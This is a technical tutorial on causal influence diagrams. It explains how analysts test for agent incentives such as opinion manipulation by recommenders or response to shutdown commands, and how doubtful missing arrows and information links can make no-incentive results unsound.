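# Reporting no-incentive results from causal influence diagrams when missing arrows are in doubt

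## How a causal influence diagram rules out an incentive

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes are a decision, the variables around it, and the utility that the decision-maker tries to maximise. Its arrows stand for possible direct causal influence. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where they help people make better choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them instead to predict how a machine-learning system will behave after training on an objective in a given environment. An analyst can work out from the graph alone, without knowing how strong any influence is, which variables the system could gain from observing and which it could gain from influencing.

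Causal influence diagrams are most valuable when they rule out an incentive. For example, a developer may want to report that a recommender system has no incentive to change its users' opinions, and sometimes the graph is enough to prove it. But the proof depends on the arrows that the analyst left out. Leaving out an arrow is a factual claim about the world, and that claim may be wrong.

### The parts of a diagram

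Everitt and colleagues use the example of a system that chooses posts to show a user. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests. They do not want the system to push the user towards stronger emotions or more polarised views because such a user clicks more predictably. The remedy in the paper is to stop rewarding the system for real clicks, and to reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts. The recommender example is an enlarged version of that design (the profile and the ratings are additions to it) with seven variables:

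- *original opinion*, what the user thinks before the system shows anything;
- *profile*, what the system can observe about the user;
- *posts*, the decision;
- *later opinion*, what the user thinks after reading the posts;
- *ratings*, scores that the user gives to a fixed list of topics;
- *preference model*, the separately trained predictor;
- *predicted clicks*, the utility.

The arrows are these:

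- original opinion → profile, later opinion, ratings, preference model
- profile → posts
- posts → later opinion, predicted clicks
- preference model → predicted clicks

The arrow from profile to posts is an information link, which is an arrow into the decision that shows what the agent observes before it acts. A directed path follows the arrows forwards, such as original opinion → profile → posts → predicted clicks. The decision's descendants are the variables that can be reached from it by a directed path. The graph must be acyclic, meaning that no directed path returns to its starting point.

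The graph gives only the structure. To turn it into a model, the analyst gives every variable except the decision a structural function, which computes the variable's value from the variables with arrows into it and a random term of its own. Later opinion, for instance, depends on original opinion, posts and a random term that covers everything about the user's week that the diagram omits. The random terms are independent. The agent supplies the decision's function by choosing a policy, which maps what it observes to what it does. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility. Infinitely many models fit the same graph, because the functions can be anything that respects the arrows.

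A model also supports interventions. Intervening on a variable $X$ means replacing its function with a constant $x$ and recomputing the variables that depend on it. The symbol $V_x$ stands for the value that another variable $V$ then takes.

### When a path carries information

Influence travels only in the direction of the arrows, but information can also travel against them. In a post for a general audience, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example that wet ground is evidence of rain, just as rain is evidence of wet ground. d-separation is the rule for deciding whether one variable can carry information about another, given what an observer already knows. Applying it means checking every path between the two variables, three nodes at a time, whichever way the arrows point.

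Information flows along a chain, such as original opinion → preference model → predicted clicks, unless we observe the middle variable. Once we know the preference model, the user's original opinion gives no further information about predicted clicks along this path. Observing the middle variable also blocks a fork, such as profile ← original opinion → preference model, where the profile and the preference model are related because original opinion affects both.

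A collider is a variable where two arrows on a path meet, such as later opinion in original opinion → later opinion ← posts. Unlike other variables on a path, a collider blocks the path unless we observe it or one of its descendants. For example, if a user who saw only mild posts ends up with an extreme view, the original view was probably extreme too.

A set of observed variables d-separates $X$ from $Y$ when it blocks every path between them. $X$ and $Y$ are then independent given those variables in every model that fits the graph. If any path stays open, $X$ and $Y$ are dependent in at least one such model.

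### Four incentives and their tests

The tests of Everitt and colleagues apply to diagrams with a single decision $D$. They cover four concepts.

*Value of information* is the gain in attainable utility from observing a variable before deciding. Write $V^*$ for the highest expected utility that any policy can reach. Then $X$ has value of information in a model if

$$V^*(\text{with the link } X \to D) > V^*(\text{without it}).$$

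The definition covers only variables that are not descendants of the decision $D$, since an agent cannot observe the consequences of a choice before making it. To test such a variable $X$, the analyst adds the link $X \to D$ if it is missing, then uses d-separation to check whether $X$ is connected to a utility node downstream of $D$, given $D$ and everything else the agent observes. If $D$ and those observations block every path, $X$ has no value of information in any model that fits the diagram.

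The same check classifies the information links already in the graph. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The system observes a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance that depends only on the step count. The estimate adds nothing useful once the system has the count, so its information link is "nonrequisite", and at least one optimal policy ignores the estimate. Deleting all nonrequisite links gives the minimal reduction, a smaller graph that two of the remaining tests use.

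A *response incentive* on $X$ exists when every optimal policy responds to changes in $X$, meaning that $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$ for some intervention $x$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the random terms. The graph allows this incentive if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to $D$, and excludes it otherwise. Designers may want the incentive, as with a shutdown button, or may want to exclude it. In the paper's example of a university that predicts applicants' grades, the predictor observes gender and high school. Gender has no bearing on grades in that hypothetical cohort, so the reduction removes the link from gender to the prediction, and the graph excludes a response incentive on gender. Race influences which high school a student attends, and the link from high school to the prediction remains, so the graph allows a response incentive on race even though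 the predictor never observes it.

*Value of control* is the gain in attainable utility if the agent could set how a variable behaves. Here the agent chooses, along with its policy $\pi$, a new function $g^X$ for $X$ that takes the same inputs as the old one:

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}].$$

The test is whether the minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. This definition doesn't require the agent to be able to influence $X$. For example, a recommender might do better if its users' original opinions had been different, even though it cannot change what those opinions were.

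An *instrumental control incentive* adds that requirement. It is an incentive to influence a variable as a means to utility, and the definition needs a two-step hypothetical. First compute the value that $X$ would take if the decision were $d$, written $X_d$. Then compute utility with $X$ at that value while everything else follows the agent's actual policy, written $U_{X_d}$. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through $X$ and one that acts in all other ways. The incentive exists if the first copy makes a difference: for some decision $d$, some observation $\mathrm{pa}^D$, and every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

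$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D].$$

The test is whether the diagram contains a directed path $D \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to U$. The part from $D$ to $X$ or the part from $X$ to $U$ may have length zero, so the utility node $U$ qualifies if the decision $D$ can reach it. This test needs no minimal reduction, because a directed path that leaves $D$ cannot return to it through an information link.

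The definition of an instrumental control incentive excludes side effects. Posts that suit a user's interests may also change the user's opinions, but if those opinions don't affect the system's reward, there is no instrumental control incentive on them. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, introduces the impact incentive, which covers both side effects and instrumental influence. A diagram allows an impact incentive on a variable whenever that variable and a utility node are both descendants of the decision. Later opinion and predicted clicks both descend from posts, so the recommender may well shift opinions. The instrumental control test shows only whether the system could gain reward through that shift.

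### What the two verdicts mean

Each test checks whether a diagram *admits* an incentive, meaning that at least one model that fits the diagram has the incentive. If the diagram does not admit it, the test gives a no-incentive result. This result is much stronger than a finding that the diagram admits the incentive, because it means that no model that fits the diagram has the incentive, whatever the model's functions and probabilities.

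A diagram admits an incentive if at least one model compatible with it has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that whenever the instrumental control test flags a variable $X$, the diagram admits the incentive. They take any diagram with a directed path from the decision through $X$ to utility and build one model. The decision is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The only optimal policy chooses 1 and earns a utility of 1. Feeding $d = 0$ through $X$ lowers utility to 0, so the model has the incentive. For a recommender whose reward is real clicks, the model describes a user whose opinion equals the posts and whose clicks equal the opinion. Such a user is unrealistic, but the model is enough for the diagram to admit the incentive.

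Finding that a diagram admits an incentive is therefore weak evidence that an actual system has one. Carey lists this among the method's limits: graphical criteria can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one is present, they do not indicate how strong an incentive is, and it is still unknown how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it. He suggests that future work might prove that nearly all models compatible with a graph have the incentives it allows, as an earlier result did for statistical dependence along open paths. Even Everitt and colleagues write at one point that the user's influenced opinion "has" an instrumental control incentive, though their theorem shows only that the diagram admits one.

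### Where the proof needs a missing path

The short proof of the no-incentive direction of the instrumental control test shows what the missing arrows do. If the graph contains no directed path from $D$ through $X$ to $U$, then either no directed path leads from $D$ to $X$, or none leads from $X$ to $U$. We fix an arbitrary policy and one setting $\varepsilon$ of all the random terms, which is like picking one user on one day.

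If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, changing the decision does not change $X$, so $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$. Setting $X$ to $X_d(\varepsilon)$ therefore leaves utility unchanged and gives $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$.

If no path leads from $X$ to $U$, then forcing $X$ to take any value $x$ leaves utility unchanged, so $U_x(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$. This includes the value $x = X_d(\varepsilon)$, so again $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$.

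The two quantities agree for every $\varepsilon$, so their averages agree for every observation the agent might make. The inequality in the definition therefore fails under every policy, so no model that fits the graph has the incentive.

The no-incentive result depends on the claim that one variable cannot affect another unless a directed path leads from the first to the second. The argument for this claim goes through the variables in causal order. In the recommender example, suppose later opinion is forced to any value. Original opinion has no arrows into it, so it stays the same. The profile depends on original opinion and its own random term, so it stays the same too. The posts don't change because the policy computes them from the profile, and the preference model doesn't change because it depends on original opinion. Predicted clicks depends on the posts and the preference model, so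 it doesn't change either. Each step relies on later opinion not being an input to the function in question. If the real function for predicted clicks did take later opinion as an input, the argument would fail at that step.

The equality must hold exactly for each $\varepsilon$ separately. An influence that affects only one user in a million breaks the proof, although the incentive it creates may be negligible. Because the equality holds for each $\varepsilon$, the proof does not need to assume that the random terms are independent. The other three tests do need this assumption because they rely on d-separation. An unmodelled common cause of two variables can therefore invalidate their results, just as an omitted arrow can.

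### What a missing arrow asserts

Someone who leaves out the arrow from $X$ to $Y$ asserts that $X$ has no direct effect on $Y$ in any case. *Causal diagrams to evaluate sources of bias*, a textbook chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), calls this the sharp causal null, meaning that the exposure makes no difference to the outcome of any individual in the study. An average effect of zero would not satisfy it if some people gained and others lost. Drawing the arrow is a much weaker claim, because it allows an effect of any size and shape, including zero.

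Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, wrote that the substantive assumptions in any causal diagram are "negative causal assertions", which are conveyed by the links missing from it. His example is a field trial in which farmers fumigate the soil to kill eelworms and so increase their oat crop. The diagram has no arrow from the eelworm population before treatment to the yield, because the investigator believes that those early eelworms do not affect the oats directly, but only through the populations measured later. Whether an effect is direct depends on which other variables are in the diagram. Pearl added that his method derives the consequences of such beliefs but does not check them. The incentive tests have the same limitation.

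Data may not reveal that an arrow is missing. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams of a situation in which $X$ affects utility. One diagram includes the arrow from $X$ to utility and the other omits it, yet both give the same joint distribution of all the variables under every policy. An analyst therefore could not use records of the system's behaviour to tell which diagram is correct. Only the diagram with the arrow correctly shows that $X$ has an instrumental control incentive.

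### The recommender's results and its doubtful arrows

With only the drawn arrows, the diagram in the recommender example admits no instrumental control incentive on later opinion. Posts influence later opinion, but no arrow leaves it, so the path that the incentive requires is incomplete. The reduction keeps the link from profile to posts because the profile carries information about the preference model through their common cause, original opinion. The minimal reduction is therefore the whole graph, and the four tests give the following verdicts.

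| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinion | admits | admits | admits | none |
| Profile | admits | admits | admits | none |
| Later opinion | not defined | none | none | none |
| Ratings | admits | none | none | none |
| Preference model | admits | none | admits | none |
| Predicted clicks | not defined | not defined | admits | admits |

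The only instrumental control incentive left is on predicted clicks. The designers intended this incentive, because it is why the system still picks posts the user will like.

Everitt and colleagues add the condition that the model must predict what the original user would click, without including changes of opinion that came from reading earlier posts. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post alone. Carey's later version rewards the clicks that the user would give after seeing content that changes no preferences. Real users click according to the opinions they actually have, so developers cannot observe these hypothetical clicks and would have to infer them under further assumptions. In both versions, whether there is a route from later opinion to the reward depends on how somebody collected and processed data. Everitt and colleagues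 note that causal relationships often follow directly from design choices, which makes them easier to know. This applies well to the formula that computes the reward, but less well to how a training set was produced.

Four arrows are doubtful, meaning the analyst can neither justify leaving them out nor show that they exist. Arrow b alone would complete a path from later opinion to predicted clicks, and so would a1 and a2 together.

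- **a1, later opinion → ratings.** The platform goes on collecting ratings after the user has begun to read recommended posts, so a changed opinion shows up in the scores. The arrow is absent only if every rating dates from before the first recommendation.
- **a2, ratings → preference model.** The scores find their way into the model's training data, perhaps because a routine retraining job takes in every record available for the user.
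- **b, later opinion → predicted clicks.** The user's current state enters the reward by a route that bypasses the model. An engineer might, for example, adjust the predictions each evening to match the clicks that the user really made that day.
- **c, posts → preference model.** The model learns from logs of the recommender's own output. What the system chose to show then determines which preferences the model can pick up, even for a user whose opinions never change.

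## What adding an arrow does to each incentive test

For most arrows, an analyst who is unsure whether one belongs in a diagram can safely draw it. An extra arrow allows an effect without requiring one, so the fuller diagram should rule out less than the sparser one. Information links are the exception, because adding one that the system lacks can make the diagram rule out an incentive that is actually present. Most of the rules below are deductions from the published tests and definitions, not published theorems, so this section includes the steps.

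### Arrows that do not point into the decision

Suppose the doubtful arrow runs from $X$ to $Y$, where $Y$ is any variable except the decision. Adding it gives the structural function of $Y$ one more input, which the function can ignore. Any model that fits the old diagram therefore also fits the new one, with the same functions, observations and choice of policies. The agent's incentives in that model are unchanged, so the new diagram admits every incentive that the old one did. It may admit others, because it also fits models in which $Y$ depends directly on $X$.

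This argument needs only the definitions of the incentives, and the graphical tests agree with it. A new arrow leaves every existing directed path in place, so any variable that met the test for an instrumental control incentive still meets it. The value-of-information test uses d-separation. Open paths stay open because the new arrow does not change what the agent observes, and colliders on those paths can only gain descendants.

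The tests for response incentives and value of control use the minimal reduction, the graph that remains after deleting useless information links. Adding an arrow cannot make a useful information link useless, because any path that was open in the original diagram stays open. The minimal reduction therefore still contains every link and directed path it contained before the arrow was added.

Adding arrows cannot take away a variable's value of information, as long as each decision keeps the same observations. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proves this, including for some problems with several decisions. It shows that if a variable has positive value of information in a model of a pruned diagram, and the pruning removed no information links, then the variable also has positive value of information in a matching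 model of the original diagram.

### A grade predictor and an accident predictor

In the grade-prediction example from *Agent Incentives*, adding one arrow can change the result. The original diagram admits no response incentive on gender because it has no arrow from gender to grade.

Adding an arrow from gender to grade opens the path gender → grade → accuracy. The predictor earns utility for accuracy, so the link from gender to the prediction is now useful, and the reduction keeps it. The diagram admits a response incentive, value of information and value of control for gender, none of which it admitted before. It still admits no instrumental control incentive on gender, because a prediction cannot change an applicant's gender.

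Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that some optimal policy is counterfactually fair towards an attribute exactly when there is no response incentive on that attribute. A policy is counterfactually fair if its decision about a person would have been the same had that person's attribute been different. For the grade predictor, the assurance that a fair policy can also be optimal therefore depends on the missing arrow from gender to grade.

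A doubtful arrow can change the result even if it doesn't connect to the utility or the predicted outcome. In another of their examples, a system estimates the risk of a car accident from marital status and home address. Age affects accident rates, but the system does not observe it. The toy diagram has no arrow from age to marital status, and it admits no response incentive on either of those two variables. Yet older people are more likely to have married. Adding the arrow makes marital status evidence of age, and therefore of accident risk, so the diagram then admits a response incentive on both age and marital status.

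An arrow into the utility is often the hardest for an outsider to judge. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this in their 2019 preprint with the graduate admissions case at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. They imagine two universities that both base admissions on department choice. One wants the right number of students in each department, while the other secretly wants to change the balance of men and women and uses department choice as a proxy for gender. Only the second may have an incentive to learn applicants' gender, because only its objective depends on gender. The people who train a machine-learning system usually know its objective, but an outside auditor may have to treat an arrow into the utility as doubtful.

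### When one check is enough

Adding an information link does not affect instrumental control incentives, because a directed path that leaves the decision cannot return to it. Adding any other arrow can create paths but never remove them, so checking the fullest acyclic diagram covers every sparser one. In the recommender example, four doubtful arrows give 16 possible diagrams. If the diagram with all four admitted no instrumental control incentive on a given variable, neither would any of the other 15.

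An extra observation can still affect whether a particular model has the incentive. Suppose the system controls a variable $X$ and earns 1 if $X$ matches a fair coin and −1 otherwise. It has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if it can see the coin, but not if it can't, because then every choice earns zero on average. But both diagrams contain the path from the decision through $X$ to utility, so both admit the incentive, and the analyst would not have ruled it out from either one.

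The other three tests also need only one check if no doubtful arrow points into the decision. However, a new arrow can make a variable a descendant of the decision, and value of information is undefined for descendants. In the recommender example, adding a1, the arrow from later opinion to ratings, makes ratings a descendant of posts, so the verdict on the value of observing ratings changes from "admits" to "not defined".

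"Not defined" does not mean "none". If a1 is absent, the system could still gain from seeing the ratings before it chooses posts. To test value of information for a variable that may or may not be downstream, the analyst should draw as many doubtful arrows as possible while keeping that variable upstream of the decision. For ratings, this means drawing a2, b and c but not a1. For the preference model there are two such diagrams, one with a1 and b and one with a2 and b, because either c alone or a1 and a2 together would place the model downstream. The basic diagram already admits value of information for both variables, so these checks cannot change the answer here, though they could if the basic verdict were "none".

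### How an information link can hide an incentive

The fitness-tracker example in the 2019 preprint shows the rule failing. The best calorie recommendation depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot see. It sees only the step count, whose accuracy depends on the tracker's firmware. The relevant arrows, leaving out the estimate of walking distance, are these:

- physical activity → step count, fitness
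- tracker firmware → step count
- step count → calorie recommendation
- calorie recommendation → fitness

Everitt and colleagues point out that better firmware would be useful because a more accurate count allows a better-informed recommendation. The firmware therefore has value of control.

Suppose the analyst suspects that the system can also read a log of the user's exercise, and cautiously draws a link from physical activity to the recommendation. The step count was useful only as evidence of activity, so it adds nothing once the system observes activity directly, and the reduction deletes its link. This also removes the directed path from firmware to fitness, which ran through that link. The diagram now admits no value of control, value of information or response incentive on either the step count or the firmware. If the system cannot read the log, all six no-incentive results are unsound.

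An information link can also create value of information where there was none. If a system sees neither activity nor the step count, knowing the state of the firmware doesn't help it, because firmware and physical activity are unrelated causes of the count. Once the system sees the count, which is a collider between them, knowing the state of the firmware helps the system interpret it, because a low count might mean an inactive user or a faulty tracker.

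We can quantify both cases with a small model. Let physical activity be high or low with equal probability. The step count shows the true activity level when the firmware works, which happens nine times in ten, and the opposite level when it fails. Utility is 1 if the recommendation suits the user's activity and 0 otherwise. The table gives the highest expected utility the system can reach.

| The system observes | As things stand | If it also knew whether the firmware worked | If it could make the firmware work |
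|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step count only | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Physical activity only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the system that sees the step count and nothing else would gain from knowing about the firmware or improving it. It is also the only one with a response incentive on the firmware, because its best policy follows the count, which a firmware fault changes. An analyst who tested only the diagrams with the fewest and the most arrows would miss all three incentives.

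### Why observations behave differently

An arrow into an ordinary variable adds an input to a function set by the environment, and that function may not depend on the new input. An arrow into the decision gives the new input to the agent, and an optimal agent will use it if doing so increases expected utility. An arrow into the decision also enlarges the set of available policies, and the best policy in the larger set may be quite different from the old one.

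The incentives depend on what the agent can already achieve. Value of information and value of control are both differences between two maximum utilities. An extra observation cannot lower either maximum, but it may raise one more than the other, so the difference can grow or shrink. In the tracker model, seeing physical activity raises the ordinary maximum from 0.9 to 1.0, and better firmware can then raise it no further. A response incentive requires every optimal policy to respond to a variable, so a single new optimal policy that ignores the variable removes the incentive.

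Adding an information link can remove an incentive for better information, such as the one on firmware, but not an incentive for direct control. The 2019 preprint separates the two by whether the path to utility passes through the decision. A direct-control path bypasses the decision and contains no information link, so no observation can break it. For example, raising the user's physical activity improves fitness directly, whatever the system observes.

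Whether observing $W$ has value does not depend on whether the analyst has drawn the link from $W$ to the decision, because the definition compares the best results with and without that link. The doubtful link still matters for the other variables, and for the response incentive and value of control on $W$.

### Testing every subset of doubtful information links

To fix this, the analyst draws every doubtful arrow that isn't an information link, then tests every combination of the doubtful information links. With $k$ doubtful information links, there are $2^k$ combinations. The analyst reports an incentive if at least one combination admits it, and a no-incentive result otherwise.

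To see why this is enough, let $G$ be the diagram without any doubtful arrows, $L$ the set of doubtful information links and $A$ the set of other doubtful arrows. Suppose for the moment that every combination is acyclic. The true diagram contains some subset $S$ of $L$ and some subset $A'$ of $A$. Write $\mathrm{Adm}$ for the set of incentives that a diagram admits. Because arrows outside the decision can only add incentives,

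$$\mathrm{Adm}(G \cup A' \cup S) \subseteq \mathrm{Adm}(G \cup A \cup S).$$

The diagram on the right is one of the $2^k$ that the analyst tests, so the combined set of incentives from all these diagrams includes every incentive that the true diagram admits. The exception is again value of information for variables that arrows in $A$ place downstream, which needs the separate checks described above.

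In the tracker example, with both the step-count link and the activity link in doubt, the analyst tests four diagrams. The union of the results includes the incentives on firmware, and the report can add that these arise only if the system sees the step count but not physical activity.

Checking every subset of the doubtful links takes 8 checks for three links and 1,024 for ten. Each check is a short graph search that a computer can run, and van Merwijk and colleagues added their value-of-information criterion to the open-source library pycid. Everitt and colleagues had already suggested repeating the analysis over several possible structures when the right one is uncertain, but they did not specify which ones. For information links, the structures to include are those formed by adding each subset of the doubtful links.

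In practice $k$ may be small, since developers normally choose what a system receives as input. Doubt arises when the system might find a source of information that they did not intend. The preprint gives the example of a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards. If a diagram shows that the player would gain from seeing the cards, that is a reason to doubt that the link from cards to decision is really absent.

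### Doubts that one extra arrow cannot express

If the analyst suspects that two variables share a cause missing from the diagram, the remedy is to add that cause as a new variable with an arrow to each of them. If neither arrow enters the decision, the argument about ignored inputs applies, and the addition can only add incentives. It can't affect instrumental control incentives, because no arrow points into the new variable and so no path from the decision can run through it, but it can affect the other three types. For example, if the accident predictor's diagram had left out age, which is a common cause of marital status and accidents, the analyst would have missed the response incentive on marital status.

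If the analyst suspects common causes among a group of variables, one new variable with an arrow to each of them covers every pair, because it can have many independent parts and each variable's function can use only the parts that concern it. If an omitted cause also affects the decision, its arrow to the decision counts as a doubtful information link, because the system's choice can then depend on that cause, for example through leaked data.

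Omitted common causes don't affect an instrumental control result, but a finding of no incentive still doesn't guarantee that the system won't influence the variable. Carey and colleagues warn that a no-incentive result has little practical meaning if one variable acts as a proxy for another. For example, a recommender might have an incentive to change the user's mood but not the user's opinions. If the posts that change moods also change opinions, the recommender could still change opinions without having an incentive to do so.

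The analyst may know that two variables are related without knowing which influences the other. The diagram cannot include both arrows, because they would form a cycle. In the recommender example, ratings may feed the preference model, which is arrow a2. But the platform might instead use the model to suggest scores that the user then accepts, in which case the arrow runs from the model to ratings. With a1 present, only the first version admits an instrumental control incentive on later opinion, so the analyst has to test both versions and combine the results. With $m$ such pairs there are $2^m$ versions, less any that contain a cycle.

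When an arrow could run in either direction, the analyst can check both versions for an instrumental control incentive at once by including both arrows and searching for directed paths. The resulting graph is not a valid causal influence diagram, but it contains every directed path in either version. If it has no directed path from the decision to the variable, or none from the variable to utility, neither version admits the incentive. If it has both paths, the incentive may still be absent from both versions, because the paths may rely on two arrows that cannot exist together.

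Arrows can also exclude each other without forming a cycle. The 2019 preprint discusses a question-answering system that predicts a share price, where traders who read the answer may move the price. Stuart Armstrong's proposed "counterfactual oracle" uses a coin flip to choose between two modes. Either people read the answer and the system's reward is always zero, or nobody reads it and the system is rewarded for accuracy. The first mode has no arrow from the world to the reward, and the second has none from the answer to the world, so neither contains a path from the answer through the world to the reward. A single diagram with the arrows of both modes does contain that path. When the analyst knows that certain arrows never occur together, testing the possible combinations separately can therefore rule out incentives that a diagram with all the arrows would allow.

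If a diagram includes feedback over time, it needs a separate copy of a variable for each time the variable matters. Suppose the recommender may also read the user's ratings, which adds a doubtful link from ratings to posts. Together with a1, this link creates the cycle posts → later opinion → ratings → posts. Such feedback is possible in the real system because Monday's ratings can inform Tuesday's posts, which then affect Wednesday's ratings. To represent it without a cycle, the diagram needs one variable for the ratings before the posts and another for the ratings after them. The information link starts at the earlier ratings, and a1 ends at the later ones.

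Splitting the variable also replaces arrow a2 with two possible arrows into the preference model, one from each set of ratings. Only the arrow from the later ratings can carry the effect of the recommender's posts into its reward, so the remaining question for the engineers is whether the training data include any ratings from after the first recommendation.

### When the incentive is wanted

Adding doubtful arrows makes a claim that an incentive is absent safer, but it doesn't help show that a desirable incentive is present. For example, a developer may want a system to respond to a shutdown command. Each added arrow that doesn't point into the decision makes the diagram more likely to admit that response incentive, so the fullest diagram is the most likely to look reassuring. But a diagram admits an incentive if even one model that fits it has that incentive. Every diagram also fits a model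 in which utility is constant, so the agent has no reason to respond to anything.

Designers can still use the graph to spot a problem. If every combination in the subset test excludes a response incentive on the command, some optimal policy ignores the command, however strong the effects are. The designers would then have to change the system's objective or what it observes.

An additional observation can remove a wanted incentive, just as an exercise log makes a step count useless. Suppose an operator gives the shutdown command on seeing signs of danger, and the command matters to the system's utility only as evidence of that danger. If the system can see everything the operator sees, it learns nothing new from the command, and at least one optimal policy ignores it. A doubtful information link is a concern here because it could remove an incentive the analyst wants. An analyst who wants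 to rely on the system's response to the command should look for combinations of links that rule out the incentive to respond, as well as those that allow it.

Positive assurance requires something more specific than the arrows. In shutdown games, a class of causal influence diagrams that Carey uses in his work on shutdown, the system is certain not to harm its human overseer if it is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. To use such a result, a developer needs evidence that the system and the overseer meet those conditions.

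### More than one decision

When a system makes several decisions, the argument about ignored inputs still works for arrows that enter no decision, because the old models still fit the new diagram and every decision keeps its observations. But the claim that information links cannot affect instrumental control paths holds only for a single decision. If a first decision influences $X$, a link from $X$ to a second decision can complete a directed path from the first decision through $X$ and the second decision to utility.

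Van Merwijk and colleagues prove a complete criterion for value of information in soluble diagrams, where one can always find the best rule for a later decision without knowing which rules governed the earlier ones. The criterion is applied by deleting useless information links one at a time until no useless links remain. A link from an ordinary variable is left at the end exactly when the variable has value of information in at least one model. Their result does not cover the value of remembering a past decision, and they leave the other three incentives to future work.

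Adding a doubtful arrow can produce a diagram that this criterion doesn't cover. Suppose an agent makes two decisions, each with its own utility and each made without observing the other. That diagram is soluble. If the first decision may also affect the second utility, drawing the arrow makes the diagram insoluble, because the best rule for either decision may now depend on the rule for the other. The fuller diagram still admits at least the incentives that the sparser one does, but there may be no complete test for which incentives it admits. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, prove that some of the conditions in a proposed test are necessary and leave open whether the others are.

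For a single decision, the table shows how drawing each kind of doubtful arrow or common cause can change a verdict.

| Doubtful absence | Instrumental control incentive | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow that does not enter the decision | Can only add | Can only add, but becomes undefined for variables moved downstream | Can only add | Can only add |
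| Information link | No effect | Can add or remove | Can add or remove | Can add or remove, but only through paths that pass the decision |
| Common cause that does not affect the decision directly | No effect | Can only add | Can only add | Can only add |
| One of two opposite arrows | Test both directions, or search with both drawn | Test both directions | Test both directions | Test both directions |
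| Feedback over time | Date the variables first | Date the variables first | Date the variables first | Date the variables first |

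## Drawing doubtful arrows by default

Leaving out an arrow can hide an incentive, but adding one never does unless it is an information link, which is an arrow into the decision. For all other arrows, this suggests drawing one from a variable to a later variable unless there is good reason to think that the first has no direct effect on the second.

The rule comes from causal inference, where researchers use directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to plan how to estimate an effect from data. DAGs are similar to causal influence diagrams but have no decisions or utilities. Health researchers in particular have written detailed advice on which arrows to draw.

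### Why the missing arrow needs the justification

The sociologist Felix Elwert gave the rationale in a 2013 handbook chapter, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Causal Diagrams*. He wrote that arrows that are present represent the analyst's ignorance, while missing arrows are "definitive claims of knowledge". He contrasted this with conventional social theory, in which theorists concentrate on justifying the relationships they think exist.

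Elwert's seminar slides, *Directed Acyclic Graphs for Causal Inference* (2019), include a graph with arrows from smoking to cancer and from cancer to death, but none from smoking to death. Anyone who uses this graph is assuming that smoking kills only by causing cancer. Most people would reject that assumption, because smoking also causes heart disease. Elwert advises anyone who disbelieves a graph to change it.

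Elwert also stressed that researchers cannot work out a causal effect from observational data unless some arrows are missing. Adding an arrow never makes this easier unless they also assume something about the form of the effects. No-incentive results depend on missing arrows too, so an analyst who hopes to report one has a motive to leave arrows out. Drawing doubtful arrows by default counteracts that motive.

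### What health researchers draw

In practice, few researchers draw arrows by default. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 234 health research articles published between 1999 and 2017. Each article either mentioned causal graphs in its title, abstract or keywords, or cited DAGitty, a program for drawing them. Only 144 made a graph available. The median graph had 12 variables and 29 arrows. Twelve variables in a fixed order allow 66 arrows, so drawing 29 amounts to claiming that the other 37 are absent. The median share of possible arrows drawn was 46%, and only four graphs had them all.

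Authors rarely defended these choices. Only eight of the 144 graphs came with citations for any of their arrows, and the citations supported drawn arrows, not omitted ones. No article reported checking its graph against the data. Tennant and colleagues suggest that researchers are reluctant to declare a possible causal relationship without strong theory or evidence. If so, their caution is misplaced, because omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one.

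The review ends with eight recommendations. Four are about the statistical analysis: state which effect the study is meant to estimate, list the variables that the graph says to adjust for, report the estimate that this adjustment gives, and justify and report any other adjustment separately. The remaining four would suit an influence diagram just as well:

- make the graph available to readers;
- include every relevant variable, even if nobody has measured it;
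- lay the graph out so that all arrows run the same way;
- generally assume that an arrow exists between any two variables, and ideally justify each omission with theory or evidence.

The sample probably over-represents DAGitty users, and Tennant and colleagues do not present it as typical of all health studies that use DAGs. The review contains some direct evidence that dense graphs are hard to read. On their first pass, the reviewers miscounted the variables or arrows in 39% of the graphs, and they made more mistakes on larger graphs. They miscounted 30% of the graphs that ran strictly downwards or from left to right, compared with 41% of those with no consistent direction, but the confidence intervals overlap enough that this difference could be due to chance.

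### Starting from a full graph and deleting

Ferguson, McCann and colleagues (2019) turned the default into a method in *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)*. A reviewer builds a graph from published studies, starting with every pair of variables connected and deleting connections that fail a series of checks. The worked example is about whether parents' past drinking affects how much their adolescent children drink.

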